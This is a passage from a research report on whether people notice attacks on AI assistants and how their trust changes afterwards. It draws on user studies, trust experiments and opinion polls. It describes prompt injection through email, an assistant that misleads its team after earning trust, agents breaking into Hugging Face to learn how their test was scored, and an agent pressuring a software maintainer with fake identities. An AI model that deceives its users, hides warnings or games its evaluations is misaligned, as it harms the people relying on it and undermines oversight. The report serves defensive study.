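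The paper also claims that people know which tasks are risky but don't act on that knowledge. Its evidence is that participants rated the medical attack the most severe (4.33 out of 5) but rarely noticed it. However, the severity question came after the questionnaire had revealed the attack, so the rating doesn't show that participants felt any danger while working. Across the nine tasks, they more often noticed the attacks they rated as more severe.

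### Operators with an alarm

In a similar military study, *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019) tested 32 US Air Force officers on eight simulated missions with an unmanned ground vehicle. An automated aid called the Sentinel watched for cyberattacks and alerted the officer to them. The researchers deliberately made it miss some attacks and raise some false alarms. They point out that the armed forces normally train operators to trust their systems rather than suspect them.

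When the Sentinel missed an attack, officers still became more suspicious. They looked for more information, took longer to decide, and disagreed widely about what to do. Gay and colleagues judged 17.2% of the responses less desirable and classed 21.9% as over-reliance on the system. When the Sentinel raised a false alarm, they judged 95.3% of the responses highly desirable. These percentages fit 64 responses to missed attacks and 64 to false alarms, or two missions of each kind per officer, so the counts would be 11, 14 and 61.

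In the simulation in Gay's doctoral dissertation, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, officers became more suspicious when an attack came with an alert, but not when an alert came without an attack. Gay concludes that alerts can prompt operators to search more widely, and that what they find may then make them suspicious. This weighs against the idea that any hint of an attack will frighten people away from a good system. At least in this simulation, officers who received a false alarm usually went on to make a good decision.

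More suspicious officers performed worse overall, but not necessarily because suspicion impaired their judgement. The researchers scored performance partly on speed, so officers who stopped to investigate lost points. Gay suggests that response time may link suspicion to performance. The missions also differed in difficulty. An attack with no alert gave officers more reason for doubt and made the right response harder to find, which could lower their scores even if suspicion helped. An officer with no suspicion would have been faster, but the over-reliant responses show the danger of trusting the system when the alarm fails.

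A 2018 experiment tested whether people could tell real GPS spoofing attacks from false alarms. In GPS spoofing, an attacker sends fake satellite signals to make a navigation system misjudge its position. Thirty-six people supervised three or six simulated drones for 18 minutes at a time while also counting road junctions in the drones' camera pictures. When an attacker diverted a drone, a notice appeared 10 to 20 seconds later, but about half of all notices were false. To tell whether a notice was real, participants had to compare the camera picture with the drone's position on the map.

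People supervising drones correctly identified about 78% of real attacks and 84% of false alarms, without formal training in spotting them. The landmarks they used most were distinctive road patterns, and those who played more video games did better. Supervising six drones instead of three didn't make them worse at telling real attacks from false alarms, although the drones took more damage from hazards. People who took longer to decide tended to be wrong more often, perhaps because they spent longer on confusing cases.

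These results are much better than HAT-Lab's, but participants only had to judge suspicions the system had already raised. The researchers didn't test whether anyone would have spotted an attack without a notice. Real attacks would also make up a much smaller share of the alarms in practice. If only five notices in 100 were genuine, people with the same accuracy would correctly recall about four diverted drones and needlessly recall about 15 others. An operator might then reasonably start ignoring the notices.

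### Supervising an agent's choices

Two more recent studies gave people the analyst's job of overseeing an agent doing routine work. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers dark patterns, which are web designs that push people into choices they might not want, such as a box ticked in advance to share personal data. In this study the website is misleading, but nobody has taken control of the agent. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and eight while watching a recording of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. They could pause the recording, or skip it if they disagreed with the agent.

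Participants avoided more of the manipulations when they supervised the agent but noticed fewer. They said they had noticed nothing manipulative in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% when working alone. The difference is small for a study of this size, but participants' explanations support it. Several had looked only at the product the agent chose and missed the pressure tactics around the others. One said that the agent had clicked on an item and that they "did not even see other ones."

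Tang and colleagues say that supervision improved avoidance in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. Part of the gain probably came from the agent. In an earlier test on the same websites, Operator avoided the manipulation on its own in 11 tasks and asked the user for confirmation in the other five. The supervised participants did worst on those five, where the agent left the decision to them and they often hadn't noticed the problem. For instance, only 25% avoided registering for an account they didn't need, and 33% found a disguised piece of information.

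### Mistakes that look like finished work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people using a programming agent. The experiment had no attacker, and the researchers planted defects in the agent's code to represent ordinary mistakes, but a saboteur's changes could look the same on the screen. Each participant did six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, had an obvious defect that failed an automatic check in two, and had a silent defect that passed the check in two. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

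Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. They did at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 tasks, but many of these checks couldn't have found the defect.

For example, one task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not. Participants checked for a risk specific to the task in 40 cases and produced evidence of the defect in 35. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 and fixed the code in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways, one by reading the code directly.

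Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another. An attacker who can choose where to hide a defect will prefer tasks like the second, so the 39% average probably overstates how many defects people would fix in a deliberate attack. The average may also be too high because participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the other three. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They didn't check more often after the feedback, but their checks were better aimed.

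A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only one of 11 when a correct answer came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, an attacker could avoid the extra scrutiny by waiting until the agent has done one good piece of work after an honest mistake.

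### Where the studies agree and differ

| Study | People tested | Did they have reason to expect a problem? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 303 online participants | A general disclaimer at the start | Noticed something in 8.6% of tasks and identified the attack in 2.7% |
| Gay and colleagues | 32 Air Force officers | An alarm that sometimes failed | When it missed an attack, 21.9% of responses showed over-reliance |
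| Drone experiment (2018) | 36 volunteers | A notice about a particular drone, false about half the time | Judged 78% of real attacks correctly |
| Tang and colleagues | 22 volunteers | No warning from the researchers | Noticed no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Knew that the automatic check was incomplete | Fixed 39% of silent defects |

The studies measured different things, so their percentages can't be ranked against each other. But people did best when something told them where to look and they had a separate source to check. The drone operators had the notice and could check the camera picture. HAT-Lab participants often had a separate source, such as the CV or the questionnaire, but little reason to open it. General advice that the AI can make mistakes is much weaker than a specific reason for doubt.

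Skilled programmers fixed more silent defects than beginners (57% against 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people), while HAT-Lab's technical professionals did no better than others. Programming skill directly helps someone see that code ignores refunds, but it helps much less with checking who published a package or whether a hidden instruction has biased the agent. Both results make sense if Li and colleagues are right that experts judge the product and overlook the process. Experience with AI agents didn't help the programmers.

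None of the studies isolates the effect of time pressure. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed twelve regular AI users before their experiment, who said they checked less when rushed. In the experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks when they caught the silent defect and 5.8 when they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone on fixing it. The drone operators who took longer did worse. They could check with a glance at the right landmark, whereas a programmer might have to devise a test. Doubling the number of drones made no difference, but that doesn't test the effect of a deadline.

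The participants had little at stake. One programmer said the tasks felt unimportant and that serious consequences would prompt more checking. In an office, a forged invoice would cost real money, which might make people more careful. But the analyst also gets hundreds of harmless emails between attacks, whereas the HAT-Lab participants faced an attack in every task, and people are unlikely to search hard for something they almost never find.

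### A test in real work

Li and colleagues suggest studying people inside organisations over weeks or months. To show whether employees notice attacks, such a study would have to plant harmless ones in an assistant they already use, at random times and rarely enough to be realistic. One planted attack per month for each of 600 employees would give 3,600 attacks in six months. At HAT-Lab's rates, employees would notice something in about 310 of them and identify about 97.

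A second group would get the same errors in the assistant's work without any sign of tampering, and a third would use the unaltered assistant. The third group would show how often people suspect a problem when nobody has planted one, which HAT-Lab couldn't measure. Comparing the first two would show whether people can distinguish an attack from a mistake. Researchers could record what employees report, whether they open the original documents and how much they continue to use the assistant, and ask every few weeks how much they trust it. If employees who miss the attacks use and trust the assistant as much as the third group does, that would favour the second view. If they gradually use it less without reporting an attack, the first view would be right about them, for the reason seen at Natanz.

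The company would need a hidden safeguard to stop a planted attack from causing a real payment or leak. Employees would also have to agree in advance to occasional tests, as many already do with fake phishing emails. Knowing about the tests would make some of them more watchful, so the study would probably overstate how often people notice attacks.

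## What happens to trust after an attack is discovered

Once the analyst notices that something is wrong, the effect on her trust depends partly on how she explains it. Beau Schelble's ARCS Lab at the University of Tennessee, which runs the Army project on compromised AI teammates, says that users usually blame a false output on the AI's incompetence and don't look for malice.

### Mistake or malice?

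The habit is usually reasonable. Suppose that in a hypothetical set of 2,000 summaries, the assistant gets 40 wrong by itself and one wrong because of an attacker. The chance that a given wrong summary is the attacker's work is one in 41, or about 2%. Investigating every error as a possible attack would mean 40 pointless investigations for each useful one.

The content of an error can change those odds greatly. Suppose that one in 1,000 innocent errors would send money to an unfamiliar account, but half of the errors caused by attackers would. Attackers would then cause about 93% of the errors of that kind. If the analyst files such an error with the other mistakes, she misses her best evidence of the attack. She will probably rewrite her instructions or ask for a better model, and the intruder will still have access. The planners of Stuxnet counted on a similar misreading at Natanz.

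People seem to doubt a machine's skill before its honesty. *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (2023) measured three kinds of trust on a scale from 0 to 100. After attention failures, such as when an assistant missed the words meant to wake it, people on average rated their trust in its ability at 49.9, in its benevolence (whether it means well) at 56.0 and in its integrity at 67.7. However, a missed wake-up word gives people little reason to suspect dishonesty, and these averages don't show how far each kind of trust fell.

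A hijacked assistant fits neither explanation well. It acted against its user only because an outsider made it, and its own failing was not resisting. The analyst could blame the attacker, the assistant, the company that sold it or the colleague who connected it to her mailbox. She may still feel betrayed. *When Robots Say No* suggests that people may hold a robot more responsible for the consequences when it declines to help than when it makes a mistake. Like a robot that declines, an assistant that deletes a warning from the bank looks as if it made a choice.

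Schelble's group expects people to be less forgiving of an AI teammate that someone has turned against them. Its three-year project, funded by the Army Research Office, began in September 2025. In one planned experiment, people will work with a helpful AI teammate and a hostile one. No results appear to be public yet.

A hostile teammate is also less useful than a helpful one, so comparing the two can't by itself show whether people are reacting to betrayal or to bad work. To separate these reactions, the researchers would need another teammate that makes the same errors by accident.

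### Betrayal by an AI teammate

The closest published evidence comes from teams whose AI behaved unethically. *Towards Ethical AI* (Schelble, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 teams, each with two people and an autonomous teammate, over three simulated missions. In each mission the teammate did something ethical or unethical, then either apologised or denied it.

Teams with an unethical teammate trusted it significantly less and trusted the team as a whole less. Neither an apology nor a denial effectively restored that trust. However, the teams' scores didn't suffer and the unethical teammates had shorter times, so a manager who looked only at results would have had no reason to step in.

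A related experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* (Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues, 2023) also studied teams of two people and an AI, but a confederate secretly played the AI. The researchers measured trust after each of three missions. Unethical acts affected nearly every measure, but trust in the AI was back at its first-mission level by the third mission.

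The two results conflict less than they appear to. The 2024 experiment tested whether particular words would repair trust, while the 2023 experiment followed trust over time. The first measurement in 2023 also came after the AI's first act, so people who regained their first-mission level of trust only returned to a level the AI had already damaged. Neither experiment shows that people came to trust an unethical teammate as much as they would have trusted an ethical one.

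Trust may have recovered because people got used to the AI's unethical behaviour, which seems to have continued in each mission, rather than because they forgave it. Similarly, in *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), ratings of the reliability and competence of a robot that helped people to bathe dropped when the researchers introduced deliberate errors, then rose almost to their starting level although the errors continued. *Do Mistakes Matter?* offers no firm explanation for the rise. An attacker would benefit if people adjusted to faults in this way.

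Apologies work better after ordinary failures. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot fetched materials and gathered information for people. It succeeded and then failed at each task, and apologised with a sad face after each failure.

| Average trust | Fetching materials | Gathering information |
|---|---|---|
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
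| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| Share of the lost trust regained | 44% | 38% |

Trust was 65.3 before the first job and settled at 61.0 after the second, so it ended only slightly lower after two failures and two apologies. There is no comparison case in which the robot failed and said nothing, so some of the recovery might have happened without the apologies.

Only part of this applies to attacks. The ethics experiments show that people can lose trust in an AI teammate for reasons that have little to do with the team's performance, and that an apology may not restore it. But in those experiments, the teammate itself acted unethically. A hijacked assistant could truthfully deny responsibility, since someone else was to blame. An assistant still under the attacker's control could make the same denial, though, so its user learns nothing from it.

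The harm also differs, because a compromised assistant works directly against the person relying on it, while the unethical teammate in these experiments didn't lower its own team's score. People might therefore react more strongly to an attack, but the experiments didn't test this.

### The same error, blamed on a hacker

The cleanest test would be to show everyone the same error, tell half of them it was a malfunction and the other half it was a hack, and then compare their trust and reliance. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, though several come close.

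In a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Integrity-Based Trust Violations Within Human-Machine Teaming*, Clark (2018) paired people with an automated teammate for a series of visual search and investment tasks. In each session the teammate committed either a competence violation or an integrity violation. People reported significantly lower trust after the integrity violation. Clark saw the work as preparation for a time when cyber warfare might make machines appear to betray their users, or actually betray them.

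She also compared people's reported trust with their behavior. The amounts they invested matched their reported trust more closely than their reliance on the teammate did, and the difference between the two kinds of violation was larger among those who had invested more. After an attack, then, neither a questionnaire nor a count of accepted answers may fully measure trust on its own. However, Clark's teammate committed two different kinds of violation, so she didn't compare two explanations of one event.

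*Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (2022) aims to match a robot's moral failure and its performance failure by the loss each causes the individual and the team. This precaution is useful for comparisons like hers. Without it, an integrity violation might lower trust more just because it did more damage.

Researchers who study automated cars have gone further in simulating attacks. In *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) had 38 drivers in a simulator do a word-search puzzle while the car drove itself. On one trip, the turn signals failed silently. On another, a ransomware message on the car's screen addressed the driver by name and demanded £200 in Bitcoin. The car kept driving normally.

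Trust scores after the ransomware and signal failure trips didn't differ significantly from those after an uneventful trip. Nine drivers took back control after the ransomware and six after the signal failure, a difference that could also be due to chance. But only 24 went back to their puzzle after the ransomware, compared with 32 after the signal failure (p = 0.017), so people apparently grew warier without reporting less trust. In their discussion, Payre and colleagues say that the ransomware lowered trust ratings more, but their main comparison doesn't support this. The clearer finding is that drivers who took back control reported lower trust than those who didn't.

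A ransom demand is also easier to notice than a dead indicator. It fills the screen, while a driver busy with a puzzle can easily miss the indicator, so any difference in the two failures' effects might arise because drivers noticed one and not the other.

Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, put 50 people in the passenger seat of a simulated robotaxi. Each took an ordinary ride, a ride on which the car changed its route without telling them, and a ride on which ransomware locked the tablet they used to control the trip. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.42 for the ordinary ride, 2.79 for the changed route and 2.62 for the ransomware. Both attacks reduced trust, but the difference between them wasn't statistically significant. Nothing on screen showed that an attacker had changed the route, yet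 trust was still 0.63 points lower than on the ordinary ride, compared with 0.80 points lower for the ransomware.

Willingness to use the service again was 2.98 after the ordinary ride, 2.21 after the route change and 1.92 after the ransomware, and the difference between the two attacks was significant. An open attack may therefore put people off a service even when it does little extra harm to their stated trust.

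Attacks might also damage trust for longer than ordinary failures do. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, found that after an ordinary failure in a simulated self-driving car, trust dropped at once but recovered fully over time. Drivers also watched the car more closely when the failure began, but stopped doing so just as quickly. In a 2024 simulator experiment by Lim and colleagues, trust fell sharply after a cyberattack and recovered only in part, although the car had gone back to driving without errors. The comparison is suggestive at best, because these were separate experiments with different events.

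### How the company responds

*Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles* (Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Lim result in its review of earlier work and reports the most detailed test of what happens once people know about an attack. The first experiment used answers from 163 people in the UK. Participants read a star-rated review of a self-driving car, including a score for its cybersecurity, and watched an animated journey in which the car repeatedly followed or overtook a bus. At the end, the dashboard malfunctioned and a warning sounded. The researchers then told everyone that it had been a cyberattack.

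Half the participants then read four statements describing a good response by the company, and the other half read four describing a bad one. The figures after the attack are averages across the security scores.

| Average trust, out of 100 | At the start | After the attack, good response | After the attack, bad response |
|---|---|---|---|
| This car | 80 | 44 | 25 |
| The company responsible for it | 70 | 48 | 18 |
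| Self-driving cars in general | 37 | 47 | 35 |

Trust in the car fell dramatically, but participants had given it the rating of 80 just after reading a favourable review and before seeing it drive. Minutes earlier, they had rated self-driving cars in general at 37. So the attack removed the trust that the review had just created, and left trust in the car close to participants' earlier rating of self-driving cars in general.

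The company's response to the attack mattered more than its reputation. A high security score before the journey made no significant difference to trust after the attack. If a company with a medium or high score responded badly, people were more likely to say it could have been better prepared than if it responded well. Experiments in Japan gave largely similar results.

Phil Morgan, the senior researcher on the team, has drawn a much stronger conclusion. According to UNSW's *One cyberattack could kill trust in autonomous vehicles* (2025), an announcement of a talk by him, most of the people tested would never get into a self-driving car again after a hack. His conclusion may rest partly on other data, because the announcement also mentions emerging evidence from Australia. The first UK experiment gives it little support. People who had read about a good response rated their likelihood of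 using other self-driving cars at about 48.5 out of 100, compared with 49.8 for all participants at the start. None of them had ridden in the car or had to get home afterwards.

The experiment can't show what effect the word "cyberattack" had, because no participants saw the same broken dashboard with a different explanation. Changing one sentence to tell half of them that the dashboard had malfunctioned would allow a comparison with a hack.

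### How far the distrust spreads

One unreliable component can lower people's trust in every component of a system, which researchers call the pull-down effect. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes a test of this effect by Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues.

Thirteen experienced fighter pilots sat in a realistic cockpit simulator and supervised four drones at a time over six scenarios. In four of the scenarios, one drone made errors. The pilots had to report unusual behaviour and choose one drone to strike a ground target. The faulty drone didn't significantly reduce their trust in the reliable ones, so the researchers found no pull-down effect, but dealing with it increased the pilots' mental workload. The researchers also gave some drones different names and suggested that their abilities differed,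 to see if this helped the pilots tell them apart, but it made no clear difference.

Lyons warned against relying on one small study, and with 13 pilots even a moderate effect could go undetected. The pilots' experience may also help explain the result, since someone who has flown for years is used to one instrument failing while the others still work.

An attack on one machine gives more reason to distrust similar machines than a fault does. If a sensor breaks on one drone, the other three are probably fine, and the pilots were right to go on trusting them. If somebody has hacked one drone, the others may run the same software and have the same vulnerability, so lower trust in all four would be sensible. Injection attacks can also transfer between AI models, as the contest described earlier showed, so a firm that finds one compromised assistant has reason to check the rest, including those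 from other suppliers.

It is hard to say whether ordinary users would extend their distrust this far or much further. In the self-driving experiment, people who read about one company's bad response rated their trust in other self-driving cars at 35, close to the 37 they gave at the start. People who read about a good response rated it at 47. The industry missed out on the trust a good response would have earned, but the bad response did little visible damage beyond that.

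Trust in human colleagues seems to suffer less. In the 2023 experiment by Schelble and colleagues, the AI's ethics mostly did not affect how much participants trusted their human teammate. Fear, paranoia and scepticism towards that teammate even decreased. The abstract doesn't explain why, but people may feel closer to a colleague when they share a problem with the machine.

Distrust also spreads by word of mouth. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams of humans and AI. They asked how people reacted when a human or AI teammate spread trust or distrust about an AI teammate. The spread depended on who started it, and a teammate whom others found trustworthy could do so. Interviews can't measure how often this happens or how much it changes trust.

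This gives the first person to explain an incident a lot of influence. The team may stop using the assistant after a software bug if the analyst's most respected colleague says a hacker has taken it over, or keep using it after a real attack if that colleague calls the attack a glitch.

The source can also be an AI teammate, a case that Duan and colleagues included. An attacker could use a compromised assistant to discredit an honest one, especially if the honest one had started to flag the compromised one's work. This would cause the loss of trust that the first view describes, but the team would still trust the compromised assistant.

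### Relying on a repaired assistant

Suppose the analyst's firm discovers that an outsider hid instructions in an email to her. For four weeks, the instructions made her AI assistant leave the bank's warnings out of her summaries, and she paid a forged invoice. The assistant's supplier says it has fixed the fault, and her manager asks whether she is ready to use the assistant again.

She could estimate the assistant's ordinary error rate by trying it out for a while. If she checks 300 new summaries and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, because an assistant with a 1% error rate would get through 300 without a mistake only about 5% of the time. But she would learn almost nothing about its vulnerability to the attack, which depended on a particular kind of email arriving. The assistant in *Learning to Lie* also played ten helpful rounds before it began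 to mislead its team.

A better test would repeat the attack with variations, but if 100 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who sent 50 emails would have a 78% chance of getting through at least once, assuming the attempts were independent.

Before relying on the assistant again, the team would need to know:

- How the attacker got in, and whether the repair closed that route or only blocked the one email that used it.
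- What the attacker left behind. A false entry in the assistant's memory, or a connector that someone added during those four weeks, could survive a repair to the model.
- When the attack began, and which decisions rested on the assistant's work after that date. The analyst may have paid other forged invoices, or ignored other warnings, that nobody has found yet.
- Which other assistants in the firm have the same weakness.
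- Who confirmed the repair, and how. The assistant can't vouch for itself, and the supplier has an interest in saying that the problem is over. Two confirmations count as two only if they come from separate evidence, unlike those of the agents Doug and Mira.
- Which of the assistant's jobs the attack affected. She might let it sort newsletters the same day and still read every message from the bank herself.
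- What would make the team stop using it again, and who has the authority to decide.

Most of these questions concern evidence the analyst can't see on her screen, so someone else will have to answer them. If nobody can, her lower trust is accurate, and an apology from the assistant shouldn't change it.

She doesn't need to return to her old level of trust either, and perhaps she shouldn't, since the assistant she trusted had been hiding her bank's messages. *When Robots Say No* proposes aiming for a "good enough" level that lets the team keep working, partly to avoid over-trust. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) develops this into "trust satisficing", which means seeking enough trust for the situation rather than as much as possible. Its framework would estimate people's trust from their behaviour during a mission and have the robot adjust its own behaviour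 in response.

The idea of sufficient trust suits a repaired assistant because the amount of trust needed can differ from task to task. Automatic adjustment is riskier after an attack, because anyone who took over the assistant would also get a running estimate of how much deception its users would tolerate. The hostile assistant in the trivia game relied on such an estimate.

The team may also start relying on the assistant again before they trust it, because an analyst with a full inbox may go back to approving its drafts while still uneasy about them. If the firm judges the recovery by how many drafts people accept, it could mistake the effect of a heavy workload for renewed trust.

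## Have real incidents reduced trust in AI or its use?

Most people who hear about an attack on an AI system were not its victims. If publicised attacks destroy trust, people should use AI less and surveys should show trust falling after the attacks, rather than the little change expected if trust usually survives them. In the United States, where most of the repeated surveys come from, use of AI rose during 2025 and 2026 while stated trust stayed flat or fell.

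### The incidents

Some incidents involved outside attackers or showed what they could do, including the Copilot flaw EchoLeak and the espionage campaign by GTG-1002, which both became public in 2025.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being hijacked by an outsider. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to learn how the agents' test was scored.

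In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on an AI agent that used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source (freely shared) software project. The maintainer refused. This was social engineering by an AI against a person.

The Hugging Face break-in could lower trust in AI, but that loss of trust would be weak evidence about whether attackers gain more by destroying trust or by preserving it. The agents misbehaved without an attacker, nobody set out to cause distrust, and the break-in didn't depend on users trusting the agents.

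### What people say about trust

Survey answers depend heavily on wording. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of American opinion on AI. All five found more negative views than positive ones, but the size of the gap varied, partly because many people choose a middle answer when pollsters offer one. A trend is therefore reliable only if the pollster asked the same question each time.

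Several organisations have surveyed people about their trust in AI. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked American adults how often they can trust information from AI. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the results of a poll by Morning Consult, a polling company, that asked American adults how much they trust AI in general. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, covers confidence in AI companies. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, surveys developers every year, and The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025) compares its last two surveys.

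| Source | Stated trust | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, US adults | Trust AI information most of the time or more: 22% (April 2025), 21% (March 2026) | Have used AI for research: 37%, then 51% |
| Laughlin, US adults | Do not trust AI at all: 27% (August 2025), 36% (May 2026) | Use chatbots: 31% (May 2024), 49% (April 2026) |
| Gottfried and colleagues, US adults | Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly: 59% (2024), 59% (February 2026) | Use chatbots: 33%, then 49%, with a changed question |
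| The Decoder, software developers | Trust the accuracy of AI output: 43% (2024), 33% (2025) | Use or plan to use AI tools: 76%, then 84% |

Trust clearly fell in two of the four rows. The one-point drop in the Quinnipiac poll is well within its 2026 margin of error of 3.3 points.

Whether Morning Consult's figures show trust rising or falling also depends on the starting date. Besides asking about AI in general, the company asks whether people trust particular AI brands "to do the right thing". Average net trust in ten leading brands (the share who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it) rose from 6.2 in January 2025 to about 12 in October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. It kept rising for months after EchoLeak became public. The fall began around the time Anthropic published its account of GTG-1002, but Laughlin notes that it also coincided with news of deepfakes, layoffs attributed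 to AI, and mental-health and privacy incidents involving chatbots.

Trust in AI brands doesn't follow how well their models resist attack. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model in the public injection contest, yet net trust in Gemini rose by six points in the United States between April 2025 and April 2026, more than for any other leading AI brand. Trust in Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest to attack, rose by 1.4 points. Few consumers follow such contests, and nearly three-quarters of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic.

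Results from other countries also suggest that security incidents are a weak explanation for falling trust. Net trust in ChatGPT rose by 11 points in Indonesia and 9.9 in India over the same year, and fell only in the United States, Canada and Australia. In Japan, trust in ChatGPT and Gemini rose along with their number of users. People in all these countries use broadly the same products, with the same weaknesses, so vulnerabilities alone could not explain why opinion moved in opposite directions, though differences in news coverage or politics could.

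Among developers, the drop in trust seems to be about AI's competence. They complained that AI-generated code is often "almost right, but not quite", and many spent more time fixing it than they had expected. In McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*, Stack Overflow's chief executive gave slightly different figures for the decline, from about 40% to about 30%. Waters (2026) points out in *Stack Overflow Survey* that the site recruited respondents mainly through its own channels, so the results may reflect its keenest users more than developers as a whole.

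Surveys have tracked concern about AI for longer than trust in it. Pew has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether they are more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. But between 2024 and 2026, the share rose from 39% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 56% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Pew ran the latest survey in June 2026, just before the Hugging Face break-in.

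### How much people use AI

AI use rose. ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users in March 2025, 700 million by September and 810 million by November, according to figures collected by the polling company YouGov. The share of American adults who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in a later survey described in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*.

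Daily use of AI at work rose from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025, and the share of people who never used it for work fell from 58% to 45%, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Firms reported slower growth in a US Census Bureau survey. On the same question, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures published in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and by the economist Alex Tabarrok in *AI and Employment*.

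None of these figures measures how much people hand over to AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts the same as someone who gives an agent access to her mailbox. In a December 2025 YouGov poll, 68% of Americans said they wouldn't let AI act without specific approval. An incident could make people more reluctant to delegate to agents even while the number of AI users kept rising.

### Polls taken after the summer of 2026

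The best comparison across the summer is a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended in early October 2026. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and threaten the future of humankind, about the same share as in August 2025. Opinion did not visibly change despite months of news about agents breaking into company networks. But the question was about humanity's future, and someone can worry about that and still trust an email assistant, or distrust the assistant without worrying about humanity's future.

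Another pair of polls can't reliably show whether concern about the pace of AI has changed. In February, 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. In October, 64% said it was developing too fast in an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pew's figures include 16% who weren't sure, while the three answers in the AP-NORC report add up to 99%. Among people who gave Pew a definite answer, 75% said "too quickly". The share therefore appears to rise by one point if the "not sure" answers count and fall by about ten if they don't, and the difference in wording could easily account for either change.

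ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports a poll from the autumn, conducted with the Washington Post and Ipsos. In it, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of many jobs being lost, and 33% of human extinction. The break-in may have contributed to the hacking figure, but there is no way to tell without an earlier answer to the same question.

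### Can surveys separate attackers from misbehaving agents?

The polls mostly can't show whether people are more afraid of attackers using AI or of AI acting on its own. The ABC question about AI hacking doesn't specify whether a criminal is directing the AI. A 2025 Gallup question covered only attacks by foreign governments. Nearly nine in ten Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the country within 20 years, according to Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025). The Reuters/Ipsos question covers only a loss of control over AI.

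In a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September 2026, most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use them to harm others (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). The survey took place two months after the agents at OpenAI had acted without an attacker. The article doesn't include an earlier result, so the gap between the two worries may have been wider before July.

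Even these two options don't cover the case of a compromised agent, whose user could reasonably choose either. To measure the effect of such attacks, pollsters would need to describe the attack and ask people whom they blame.

### What organisations have done

Security specialists have become more alarmed about AI. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 87% of respondents said AI-related vulnerabilities had increased in 2025, a higher share than for any other risk. Online fraud and phishing came next at 77%. The report calls AI-related vulnerabilities the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025, but the survey asked only whether each risk had increased, decreased or stayed the same, not how fast it was growing. The respondents were senior executives, cybersecurity leaders and representatives of civil society, so the result doesn't describe the general public.

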